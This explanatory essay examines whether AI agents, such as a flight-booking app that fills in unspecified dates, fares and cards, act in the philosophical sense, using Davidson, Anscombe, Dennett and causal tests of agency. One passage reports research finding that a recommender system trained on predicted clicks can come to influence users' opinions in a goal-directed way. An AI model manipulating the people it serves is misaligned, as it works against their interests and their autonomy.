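# Agency in computer systems: who acts when a system fills in steps the user left open

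## Acting, using a tool and leaving a step open

Agency is the capacity to act, meaning to do something as opposed to having something happen to one. Philosophers have studied it mostly in people and sometimes in animals. It has become a practical question about computers because of AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that carry out tasks by operating software. They can search, fill in forms, edit files and make payments. Engineers call these systems agents, but that label does not settle whether they act in the philosophical sense or are tools, meaning things whose operation counts as part of what their users do. Many of the disputes concern steps that the user never mentioned.

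Suppose a traveller types "book me a cheap flight to Rome next week" into an app. She has fixed the goal, but left open nearly all of the means of reaching it. She hasn't said which day she wants to leave, whether she needs a return flight, which airport and airline to use, whether the ticket should be refundable, or which of her two cards to charge. She also hasn't said whether a €40 fare counts as cheap if the plane leaves at 5:50 in the morning and her suitcase costs extra. Each of these is an unspecified step, a choice that her request left open and that something has to settle before a ticket can be booked.

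Whether something is a goal or a means depends on which purpose one starts from. If she is going to Rome for her sister's wedding on Saturday, the flight is itself a means, and a ticket for a flight that lands on Sunday is useless to her even though it matches everything she asked for.

### From the request to the ticket

The AI model inside such an app takes in text and produces more text. It can buy things only through an ordinary program wrapped around it, and the two run in a loop.

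First the program assembles a text containing standing instructions from the deployer (whoever puts the system to work and gives it access, here the company that runs the app), some stored facts about the traveller, a list of the available software operations, and her sentence. The model uses this text to produce a short plan, such as to find fares, compare them and pay. It then produces a software call, a line in a fixed format that names one operation and fills in its fields. For the Rome trip, that might be a search for flights from London for one adult, out on Tuesday and back on Friday, with the lowest price first. The program runs the search and adds the result, say forty fares, to the end of the text. The model produces its next call from the longer text, and the process repeats until the model produces a closing message instead of a call or the program stops to ask the traveller something.

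Vague terms must become specific values in this process, because a date field cannot hold "next week". Andrew Jordan is chief technology officer of Travelport, which connects airlines and hotels to booking sites. In an interview reported by Mills (2026) in *Seeking Value*, he said that an assistant sending someone to New York "can't drop you in Philly and say, well, we're close". Adding words to a request does not always make it specific enough. Mills points out that a request to book "within company policy" leaves open whose policy applies and which of its restrictions matter.

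The values come from several places, though, and the model is only one of them. In a typical app the Rome request might go like this:

| Left open | Where the value comes from | When it becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Departure airport | Home airport in the traveller's profile | Before the model produces anything |
| Dates | The model's output | First search call |
| What "cheap" means | A deployer's rule, or the sort order in the model's call | First search call |
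| Airline | The model's output, working from the order of the results | Choice of fare |
| Refund terms | Whatever comes with the lowest fare | Choice of fare |
| Bags and seat | Options pre-set on the booking site | Checkout |
| Card | The default card in the traveller's account | Payment call |

Two of the seven come from the traveller, who may have set her home airport and default card years ago for some other purpose. One comes from a company she may never have heard of. The refund terms came with the price, without anyone choosing them or any field specifying them.

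Until the payment call, all of this can still change at no cost. Nambi Palanivelu of Cognizant, which presented the series that included the Travelport interview, drew the line there, saying that the AI can reason and recommend, but "the system of record has to commit."

To book a flight, the app needs the customer's personal information, including payment details, as CBS News noted in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). This access gives the system a permission in the technical sense, meaning what it is able to do regardless of its instructions. A stored card that can pay for a €40 seat can usually pay for a €400 one. Providers therefore add confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on the size of a purchase, according to *From Chatbot to Checkout*, in which the policy group Future of Privacy Forum reviews software that shops for people. A prompt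 reading "non-refundable, €40, card ending 1182, confirm?" lets the traveller decide several open steps herself just before the purchase, provided she reads it.

### Doing something and having it happen

A patient's arm goes up both when a nurse lifts it while the patient sleeps and when the patient wakes and waves, but only the waving is something the patient does. Explaining this difference is what philosophers call the problem of action. Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it.

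According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, the most widely accepted account of what makes a movement an action is a causal one that Donald Davidson developed from the 1960s on. A movement is an action when the person wants some end and believes the movement will bring it about, and the want and belief together cause the movement. Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and thinks he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and know that the barber sells it, but if the soda played no part in sending him, it is not why he went. On this view, the traveller's typing is clearly an action, since she types because she wants to be in Rome and believes the app will get her a seat.

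Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in *Intention* (1957) that we can't say exactly what someone has done until we choose a description of the action. Her best-known example is a man who is moving his arm, working a pump, filling the cistern of a house and, because someone has contaminated the source, poisoning the people who live there. All four descriptions fit the same set of movements. Whether he acts intentionally depends on which description we use, just as Oedipus struck a man intentionally and struck his father unintentionally with the same blow.

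Anscombe tests whether an action is intentional by asking the person "Why are you doing that?" in the sense that calls for a reason. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on her view, the question does not apply if the person was unaware of doing the thing or knows of it only by having noticed it. The traveller can say why she was booking a flight to Rome. If asked why she was buying a non-refundable ticket, she can only say that she learned it was non-refundable from the confirmation email. So she booked a flight intentionally, but if she also bought a non-refundable ticket, she did not do that intentionally.

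A woman moves her finger, flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar outside. We can describe what she did narrowly, as moving her finger, or broadly enough to include the consequences, which Joel Feinberg called the accordion effect. Davidson held that she performed only one action, however broadly we describe it. "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," he concluded. In his view, the action is hers because she did it intentionally under at least one description, so an unintended result, such as alerting the burglar, can still be something she did.

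All of this starts from creatures that nobody doubts can act. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), the philosopher Hong Yu Wong distinguishes two problems that are easily confused. The problem of action asks which parts of a system's behaviour are things it does. The problem of agenthood asks whether the system can do anything at all, and it has to be settled first wherever the answer is in doubt. We can already tell an output that a program produced through learning from one that a faulty circuit produced. That looks like the difference between something a system does and something that merely happens, but Wong warns that it does not yet show the program to be active in any substantial sense; people also say that detergent cleans stains, without taking detergent to be an agent.

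Finding that software lacks wants and beliefs like Larry's would not settle the matter either. Philosophers have modeled agency on human intentional action, and Pacherie (2026) argues in *Agency* that this makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. Ants building a nest are doing something in a sense that a fire burning a log is not. Formal definitions of an agent try to set a lower threshold than human intentional action.

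### When the user gets the credit

The accordion effect applies to actions done with tools. In one of Davidson's examples, a man swings a bat, the bat hits a ball and the ball goes through a window. The man broke the window, and nobody says that the bat did. The bat's part in the event follows from how he swung it, and he relied on that.

The accordion effect tends to fail when a second person acts between the first person's action and its result. Causing someone to move a finger is different from moving that person's finger, as Fockner (2013) writes in *What is the accordion effect?*, in a discussion of Feinberg. In Davidson's example, Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith does so intentionally. It does not follow that Jones shot Clifford, and people may disagree over whether Jones killed him.

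Who chose the Rome ticket therefore depends on the app's role. If the app is like the bat, the traveller bought a non-refundable ticket without meaning to. If it is more like Smith, she asked for a ticket and the app picked that one. Ordinary speech is little help, because people say "I booked a flight" when an assistant did all the work and "the app booked me onto the 5:50" when they are annoyed.

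She could settle more or less of the trip herself. If she enters the flight, the fare and the card on an airline's website, the site is a tool just as a pen is. If she tells a program to buy the first direct fare under €60 for Tuesday's noon flight, she does not know when the purchase will happen, but she has fixed nearly everything about it that she could care about. Her actual request settles less than that. She would settle less still if she typed "sort out a few days away for me", which would leave even the choice of Rome to the system.

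A tool doesn't stop being a tool just because its user leaves some steps open. A washing machine sets its own water level, but whoever pressed the button still did the washing. There is a good argument for applying this widely. Davidson observed that someone who raises an arm intends whatever muscle movements it takes, even if they can't name a single muscle. By the same reasoning, the traveller could be said to intend whatever it takes to get her to Rome cheaply, including the refund terms.

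The argument works for details she would not care about. Which server handled the search matters no more to her than which muscle fibres fired. But she might well have paid €15 more for a ticket she could cancel, and "whatever it takes" is a poor description of a choice she had a view on but was never asked about. The app also needs something to stand in for her judgement, which the washing machine does not, because a suitable fare depends on what she would want, while a suitable water level depends on the load.

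A known problem with the causal theory adds to the difficulty. Davidson imagined a man who shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The gunman wanted the death and caused it, yet he does not seem to have killed intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one promising repair is to require that the result come about roughly as the person planned. The traveller planned very little of how she would get her flight, since the model wrote most of the plan after she pressed enter. She still intended to get a flight, but her claim to have done the particular things that got it is weaker than if she had planned the steps herself.

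Some steps can't be handed over because they only count if a particular person takes them. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026), a notice of 11 November, gives the example of checking in, where a human has to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. Software could tick the box and leave the same record, but no one would have acknowledged anything. United Airlines also warned of "unintended purchases". As Anscombe argued, an action can be intentional under one description and not under another, and here the customer very often did intend to buy something, but not what was bought.

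### Caused, to blame, liable

Suppose the app buys the non-refundable fare and charges it to the traveller's default card. The card draws on an account she shares with a flatmate, and the rent payment bounces. "Who did it?" is at least three questions, and they can have different answers.

One is about causal responsibility, which means having brought about the outcome, whether or not one is to blame. Her sentence, the deployer's rule about low prices, the model's output and the default-card setting all helped to empty the account. Feinberg noticed that "responsible" sometimes means only this, as when people say that low pressure is responsible for the bad weather. "The AI was responsible for the booking" can be true in that sense without implying that the AI is to blame.

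Someone is morally responsible for an action when they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it, and that depends heavily on what they knew. According to *Anscombe's Intention*, philosophy teaching material from God and the Good Life, to hold someone responsible for an action under some description, we need to ask whether they knew, or should have known, that the description was true of what they were doing. The man at the pump who doesn't know about the poison causes the deaths, but the blame belongs to whoever contaminated the water. The traveller could hardly have foreseen which card the app would charge. The developer could have foreseen that many people have two cards and would like to be asked which one to use. But the flatmate could still end up short of rent even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. If the software is not a fitting target of blame either, there may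 be no one to blame even though it seems that someone should answer for what happened, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

Liability means being legally answerable, and it may not require blame. In the United States, the starting point for a purchase like this one is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 of the 50 states have adopted. It covers "electronic agents", a term broad enough to include a subscription form, and its drafters in the 1990s thought of such programs as tools of whoever uses them. The Future of Privacy Forum interprets the Act to mean that software can probably bind a person to a contract even if no human reviewed the deal. So the traveller may owe the €40 even though she did nothing wrong and never saw the fare.

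The Act lets an individual get out of a transaction if there was no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this holds even when the error was the user's own. A traveller who carelessly typed the wrong city into an app with no confirmation step may be at fault and still not have to pay, and the provider cannot override that rule with a clause making customers liable for every mistake.

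## Thermostats, mice and robots: tests for telling an agent from a device

Whether the booking app is more like Davidson's bat or Smith, the man who did the shooting for Jones, depends partly on whether the app can act at all. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several general tests for this, and many of them use a thermostat as an example. A basic thermostat has a temperature sensor and a switch that turns the boiler on when the room is colder than the setting on the dial and off when the room is warm enough. Although the device is very simple, "it's trying to keep the room at 20 degrees" is a good description of how it behaves.

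### Predicting with beliefs and desires

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The first is to work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. The second is to assume that it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict what an alarm clock will do, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. We routinely do this with other people. It also works with a chess computer, which we can predict won't take a knight if that would lose it a rook.

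Dennett held that if we can predict a thing's behaviour reliably and extensively by attributing beliefs and desires to it, then it really does have them, because that is all there is to having them. By this test, a thermostat only just qualifies. It "believes" that the room is too cold, "wants" it warmer and turns on the boiler.

With people, animals and computers, we can often use the intentional stance to work out things that we have no other practical way of knowing. The stance also seems to apply to everything else. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and then correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett, who raised this example, answered that we invented those beliefs to fit what we already knew about the lectern.

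By that standard the thermostat does little better than the lectern, since anyone who knows the rule "below 20, switch on" can predict it just as well. An engineer doesn't need to attribute beliefs to it, though its owner might, and it would be odd if it had beliefs for one of them and not for the other. Dennett replied that we can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict, particle by particle, every finger movement a stockbroker makes while phoning in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. If they saw only that, they would miss that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

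The difference between a thermostat and a person is then one of degree. Connected to different equipment, the thermostat's mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is hardly about heat. But suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that it can be told how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. Suppose it also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and makes its internal states more definitely about heat and about this room. No single addition turns it into a believer. The Rome app is far beyond the simple thermostat, because the description "it's looking for the lowest fare" lets us predict searches that hardly anyone could predict from its code.

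### Choosing what to look at

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, proposed three guidelines for identifying an agent, none of which refers to beliefs or desires. An agent is interactive (it changes its state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). All three apply only at a chosen level of abstraction, the set of features an observer decides to track.

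A basic thermostat is interactive but not autonomous or adaptable, because its switch moves only when the temperature or the dial does, and its rule never changes. A newer model that learns when the household gets up is harder to classify, because two observers can correctly describe it in different ways. A resident who sees only the display will notice that it changes at half past six with no prompting and that its schedule shifts over the weeks, so to the resident the thermostat meets all three guidelines. An engineer who can see the clock signal and the learning program will call the half-past-six change a response to that signal, and will find that the learning follows a fixed rule.

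Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that this approach is too generous. Floridi and Sanders first define an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and they accept that on this definition "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake", where Jan is a human. Van Lier asks what "agent" then adds to "cause" or "force". The three guidelines do exclude earthquakes, which don't revise their own rules, but they may still be too broad. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that the tentacles of an octopus meet all three, which would make each tentacle an agent alongside the octopus.

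### Goals against fixed rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two families of explanation for a system's behaviour. Device explanations are rules that go straight from what the system has just received to what it does next. Agent explanations name a goal and assume that the system mostly picks the best available move towards it. The better a family predicts the observed behaviour, the more probable it becomes:

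P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

Here x is the sequence of inputs the system received and y is the sequence of its outputs. M_g is the average probability of those outputs under the agent explanations, and M_d is the same for the device explanations. The formula is Bayes' rule. The starting odds don't appear because Orseau and colleagues give each family of explanations a starting probability of one half, and the halves cancel.

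Suppose a small robot makes five moves across a floor. In this invented example, each move has a probability of 0.9 if the robot is heading for its charging dock and 0.5 if it is following a certain fixed rule. The probability of all five moves is 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, under the first hypothesis and 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, under the second. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the probability that the robot is an agent is now 0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031), or about 0.95. After one move it would have been only 0.64. But these results depend on which fixed rule is used for comparison, and with a rule that also gave each move a probability of 0.9, the result would be one half.

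In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family had four goals, one per balloon. The device family covered every rule that picks the next move from the last move and whatever is directly in front, roughly 10¹⁴ rules in all. The comparison strongly favoured the device family when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps. It also favoured the device family when the triangle followed the walls, even though it sounds natural to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls". When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the comparison favoured the agent family by more than 900 to 1. It favoured the agent family again when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the route needed only 36. For a hundred random moves, the device family received a probability of 92 per cent, although neither family predicted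 the moves well.

The test classified one path differently depending on which goals the researchers allowed. The triangle set off towards one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to another. The triangle was almost certainly an agent if the agent family included explanations in which the goal could change along the way, but a fixed rule explained the path better if the goal had to stay the same. The probability that something is an agent therefore depends on which explanations the observer has thought to include. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

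They treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. Simplicity matters because, in the general version of the method, a device explanation that takes ℓ bits to write down starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is clearly on the agent side. Even the part of it that picks moves without looking ahead is easier to describe by its goal of winning than by its enormous list of numerical parameters.

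### The mouse on the ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, if its actions had different effects. They argue that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe does everything that something trying to stop the water would do. By their definition it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

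Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can head left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left gets it 30 per cent of the time. The basic causal graph is a chain:

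choice (D) → position (X) → cheese or no cheese (U)

Kenton and colleagues then add a second layer to the graph, with one "mechanism" for each of these variables. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the one for the outcome is where the cheese usually is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its decision rule changes too. If the cheese is now usually on the left (q = 0.1), the mouse switches to heading left. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way (p = 0.25), it also switches, because heading left is now the best way to land on the right. The first result adds an arrow to the graph from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule, and the second adds one from the ice mechanism. In a sense these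 arrows point backwards in time, since they run from the mechanisms for events after the choice to the rule that produces the choice.

A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter makes whether the mouse gets cheese independent of where it ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so the ice mattered only as a means. The mouse's response to the cheese doesn't depend on anything later in the chain, and it disappears only if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes. The procedure uses this pattern to label D as a decision and U as what the decision is for, without assuming that the mouse is an agent or that it likes cheese.

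The thermostat fails this test. If someone converts the heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold. But designers who knew about the conversion would have built the thermostat differently, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, for most systems that learn by trial and reward, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because the policy no longer changes. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead considers the machine without its creation process, and looks for a consistent way to interpret its internal states as beliefs about a decision problem with incomplete information.

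The causal test can also reveal goals that nobody intended. Some researchers had proposed that a system recommending content should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the real user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks, so a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and therefore the system's policy. By their definition, this dependence is evidence that the system influences people in a goal-directed way.

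*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for AI agents, while noting that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study humans do. But the definition is hard to apply to a real system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the same causal model can be drawn with or without the extra layer of mechanisms. An example with the same structure as the mouse's contains an agent only when that layer is included.

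The procedure also assigns all decisions to a single agent when two agents have the same goal, as when a robot helps a human. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to fix it. It matters for delegation because a good assistant is supposed to share its user's goals. The better the Rome app served the traveller, the harder it would be to separate the app's choices from hers with this method.

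### Five dimensions instead of one answer

These tests all try to sort systems into agents and non-agents, or to estimate the probability that a system is an agent. Dung instead scores a system separately on five dimensions in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. He doesn't score a thermostat, so the last column here applies his definitions to a basic one.

| Dimension | What counts towards it | Minimal examples | A basic thermostat |
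|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining certain states despite disturbances | All living beings; a chess engine | A little: it maintains one temperature |
| Autonomy | Starting its own behaviour; learning about the world | All animals; a learning program that plays games | Minimal: it needs no prompting but learns nothing |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | All animals; goal-directed robots | Some, through the boiler |
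| Planning | Planning ahead; learning that one thing is useful for getting another | Scrub jays; systems that learn by reward | None |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons and being able to reflect on them | Humans; perhaps intelligent animals | None |

Goal-directedness comes first because, according to Dung, a system with none is not an agent. A pocket calculator has none, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state, and saying that it wants to get its sums right explains nothing about it. A chess engine has some, since "it's trying to capture the queen" can help us understand its moves. This test is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but Dung's other dimensions are meant to pick up differences that the stance misses.

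One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems can't be ranked. Dung thinks a language model that can only produce text lacks both autonomy and efficacy. A thermostat scores higher on those two dimensions, but that doesn't give it more agency overall.

The choice of dimensions is open to dispute. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight, including embodiment and having parts that work together. He applies them to a video recommender that maximises viewing time. It scores high on goal-directedness, low to moderate on autonomy because it only responds to users, and very low on embodiment. Crook thinks this combination is risky. People recognise agents largely by their bodies and self-initiated movement, but flexible and effective pursuit of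 a goal also makes an agent hard to deal with, and a recommender can have that without a body.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no test can avoid choices like these. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that applying any of these conditions requires a prior decision that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the full set of decisions a reference frame.

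A thermostat is an agent in some frames and not in others, because each test depends on a choice about how to describe it. Someone has to decide whether its boundary goes around the unit on the wall or also takes in the boiler. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causes the model includes, as Kenton and colleagues said of their own method. It is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule that sets the output. As for goals, Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, and even that fits the goal "set the temperature to 20".

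*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency depend on someone's perspective rather than being an objective feature of a system. It instead proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, with genuine agency only in the highest.

The objection is a fair response to Abel and colleagues' wording, because they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their examples support the weaker claim that we have to choose a frame before we can say whether a system is an agent. Some frames may still be better than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a way to choose. That standard easily handles the broken thermostat. "It always outputs 20" predicts everything the thermostat will ever do, so attributing a goal to it adds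 nothing, just as attributing beliefs to the lectern adds nothing. They also leave a formal proof of their main claim to later work.

The boundary is the hardest of these choices to make for AI agents. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing with it. We could draw the boundary around the model inside the Rome app, in which case the default card came from outside. We could draw it around the whole app, including its stored profile and default card, in which case the app picked the card. Or we could draw it around the app and the traveller together, in which case the app counts as part of her, as the stick can count as part of the person holding it.

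### Passing a test and being to blame

The mouse clearly passes the causal test, but nobody would blame it for taking the cheese. Blame depends largely on what a system knew or should have known, which none of these tests measures. Dung sets aside moral agency, the capacity to act on moral reasons, because agency in general doesn't require it.

Floridi and Sanders call some artificial systems moral agents, but they separate this from responsibility. Their moral agents need neither free will nor mental states. An agent is good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any of them violates it. Suppose the threshold is that a child's bedroom must never fall below 12 degrees, and the learning thermostat lets it drop to 9. At the resident's level of abstraction, the thermostat would be an evil agent, but we would still have to find out who was responsible. *Ethics of Designing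 Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to ask whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

The same problem arises if an electrician wires a heater to cool instead of heat and the pipes freeze overnight. By the causal test, a basic thermostat is not an agent, but one that learned to reverse its own switching would be, even if it learned too slowly to save the pipes. In both cases, the electrician's blame depends on what he knew about the wiring, and the manufacturer's depends on whether it should have fitted an alarm.

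## Whether a language model that runs software chooses what it does

A traveller asked an app for a flight next week, and the app searched for one on Tuesday. The date came from the app's large language model, which produces text piece by piece. Neither the traveller nor anyone at the company that runs the app picked it. If a human travel agent had done the same, we would readily say that the agent chose the day.

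The engineer Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that we shouldn't say this of a language model. At each step, the model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a program usually draws the next token at random according to them:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

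Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 the probabilities are 0.6 for Tuesday, 0.3 for Wednesday and 0.1 for Thursday. Lowering T to 0.5 changes them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A developer can also limit the draw to the two most likely tokens, which rules out Thursday, or have the program always take the most likely one, which is Tuesday.

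When the program draws tokens at random, two travellers who type the same sentence may get different days. Keshet is right that this variation is not choice, because randomness makes an outcome unpredictable without making it anyone's own. But if the program always takes the likeliest token, we can still ask whether the system chose Tuesday. Anything in the system that resembles choosing would have to be in the calculation that gave Tuesday a probability of 0.6.

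### Commitments and neurons

Keshet's full argument has four premises. The first is that only agents whose actions express commitments can be morally responsible. Someone who deceives a friend can answer for it because she has committed herself to a course of action, which someone who hurts a friend during an epileptic seizure has not done.

The second premise is that such commitments require intrinsic intentionality and the ability to take an action as one's own. Intrinsic intentionality means having states that are about something for the system itself. If I think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, I am mistaken, whereas a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. People take an action as their own when, for example, they admit to having broken a promise.

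The third premise is that an agent with both of these has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility. The fourth is that systems built on transformers, the design behind most language models, have neither. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems.

Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise. Keshet supports it partly by describing the mechanism. The model takes in tokens, uses learned operations to produce probabilities, and outputs a token, and nothing endorses the result at any step. But a similar description fits a brain. A neuron fires when the signals reaching it add up to a threshold, chance partly determines whether a signal gets across, and no single step contains a commitment. If such a description ruled out choice, it would also rule out the traveller's choice of Rome.

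Critics had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by statistics, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joked in a 2022 tweet, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, Symons and Abumusab (2024) object that this gets rid of the puzzle about machines only by denying that human agency is special.

Keshet can avoid Altman's conclusion because he allows that a physical process might give rise to intrinsic intentionality, so brains can have it. But then the fact that the model is a mechanism that runs on probabilities doesn't count against its having intrinsic intentionality, and Keshet needs some other difference between the model and a brain.

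He points to the way models learn. A model trained on text learns words only through their relations to other words, so in his view nothing connects those words to the world. He adds that images and sound help only a little, because models that take them in still rely mostly on text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that complicates this view. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. The experiment shows that learning from sequences of symbols can produce more than a record of which symbols tend to follow which, though, as Freire and colleagues caution, it doesn't show that a model understands anything in the human sense.

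Keshet also says that training uses no sampling and only teaches a model to predict the next token. That describes the first stage of training, but developers of AI agents commonly then have the model generate its own attempts at a task and reward the ones that succeed, so the model's sampled outputs help shape it.

### What functionalists and compatibilists can reply

Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of its causal role. On this view, the belief that it is raining is roughly the state that rain tends to cause and that leads people to take umbrellas. Keshet replies that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. Most functionalists would agree, since their theory also concerns what happens between input and output. They would add that a state means something to a system simply by playing the right role in that process. Keshet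 denies this, but his reply gives functionalists no new reason to reject it.

Compatibilists hold that an action can be free even though it has causes, as long as those causes include a process that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts this standard and says language models fail it because they follow statistical correlations and do not recognise reasons as reasons.

Part of this can be tested. If the traveller adds that her sister's wedding is on Saturday, the app should stop considering flights that land on Sunday, and a good current model will usually do so. A process that responds to reasons should also ignore what isn't a reason, and language models do this less well. Perrier and Bennett (2025) point out in *Position* that small changes in wording can lead to very different outputs. If the app changes the departure day because she began her request with "hi", it is responding to something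 that isn't a reason. Responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, whereas Keshet's premise is that models have none.

He also gives an example about ownership. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People contradict themselves too, but we can remind them of what they said last week. A model can also respond to the contradiction if someone shows it both passages. Otherwise, nothing connects the two conversations unless the surrounding software has stored the first.

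Keshet's argument does not support everything his title claims. Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only about moral responsibility, and the mouse on the ice seems to choose a side without being open to blame.

### When the goal comes from someone else

A different argument concerns the source of a system's purposes. Rainer Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, holds that an agent needs an intention of its own, an internal representation of its situation, an alternative it could have taken and a moment of conscious decision. He argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. In his view, their results vary because developers built in randomness, and when a product fails to serve its purpose, its makers adjust it as they would any tool. Rehak worries that calling such systems agents draws attention away from the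 companies and authorities that use them for their own ends. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, similarly deny that current systems have genuine agency, because these systems operate within pre-programmed objectives.

In her 2025 essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who said on television that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and can monitor and reflect on itself, and says that machines can't currently do this. She also argues that AI *should* remain a tool under human control. That could be true even if some existing systems already do things that tools do not.

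People often take their goals from others as well. A human travel agent gets the destination and budget from a customer and the sales target from an employer, and still chooses the flight. Rehak notes that when engineers first called machines "autonomous", they meant only that the machines had some flexibility in how they reached a goal, while people set the goals and rules. Many employees work under the same arrangement, and we don't consider them tools.

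The argument is stronger if it is about having any ends of one's own, regardless of who set the current task. The travel agent wants her wages, agreed to take the job and can leave it. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) describes a symposium in May 2026 at which the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre contrasted agents in the philosophical sense, which pursue their own ends, with AI systems, which pursue assigned ones. Another speaker, Jeff Sebo, warned against holding AI to a stricter standard than people, whose biology and upbringing also shape what they want.

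So whether a goal is someone's own may depend on what they can do with it, such as weigh it against other goals, revise it or refuse to pursue it. It can't depend on where the goal came from. Language models refuse some requests because developers trained them to, but a woman whose parents taught her not to steal is still the one who refuses to steal. However, she can resist attempts to change her mind, whereas a developer can usually remove a model's refusals by retraining it.

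The argument from outside purposes also applies better to goals than to means. Rehak says that the results of AI systems come mainly from design decisions. That is true of the rule about low prices, which somebody at the app's company wrote. It is much less true of the date, Tuesday, because the company decided that the model would fill in a date but not which one. This is a good reason to hold the company responsible for leaving the date to the model, but not to say that the company chose Tuesday.

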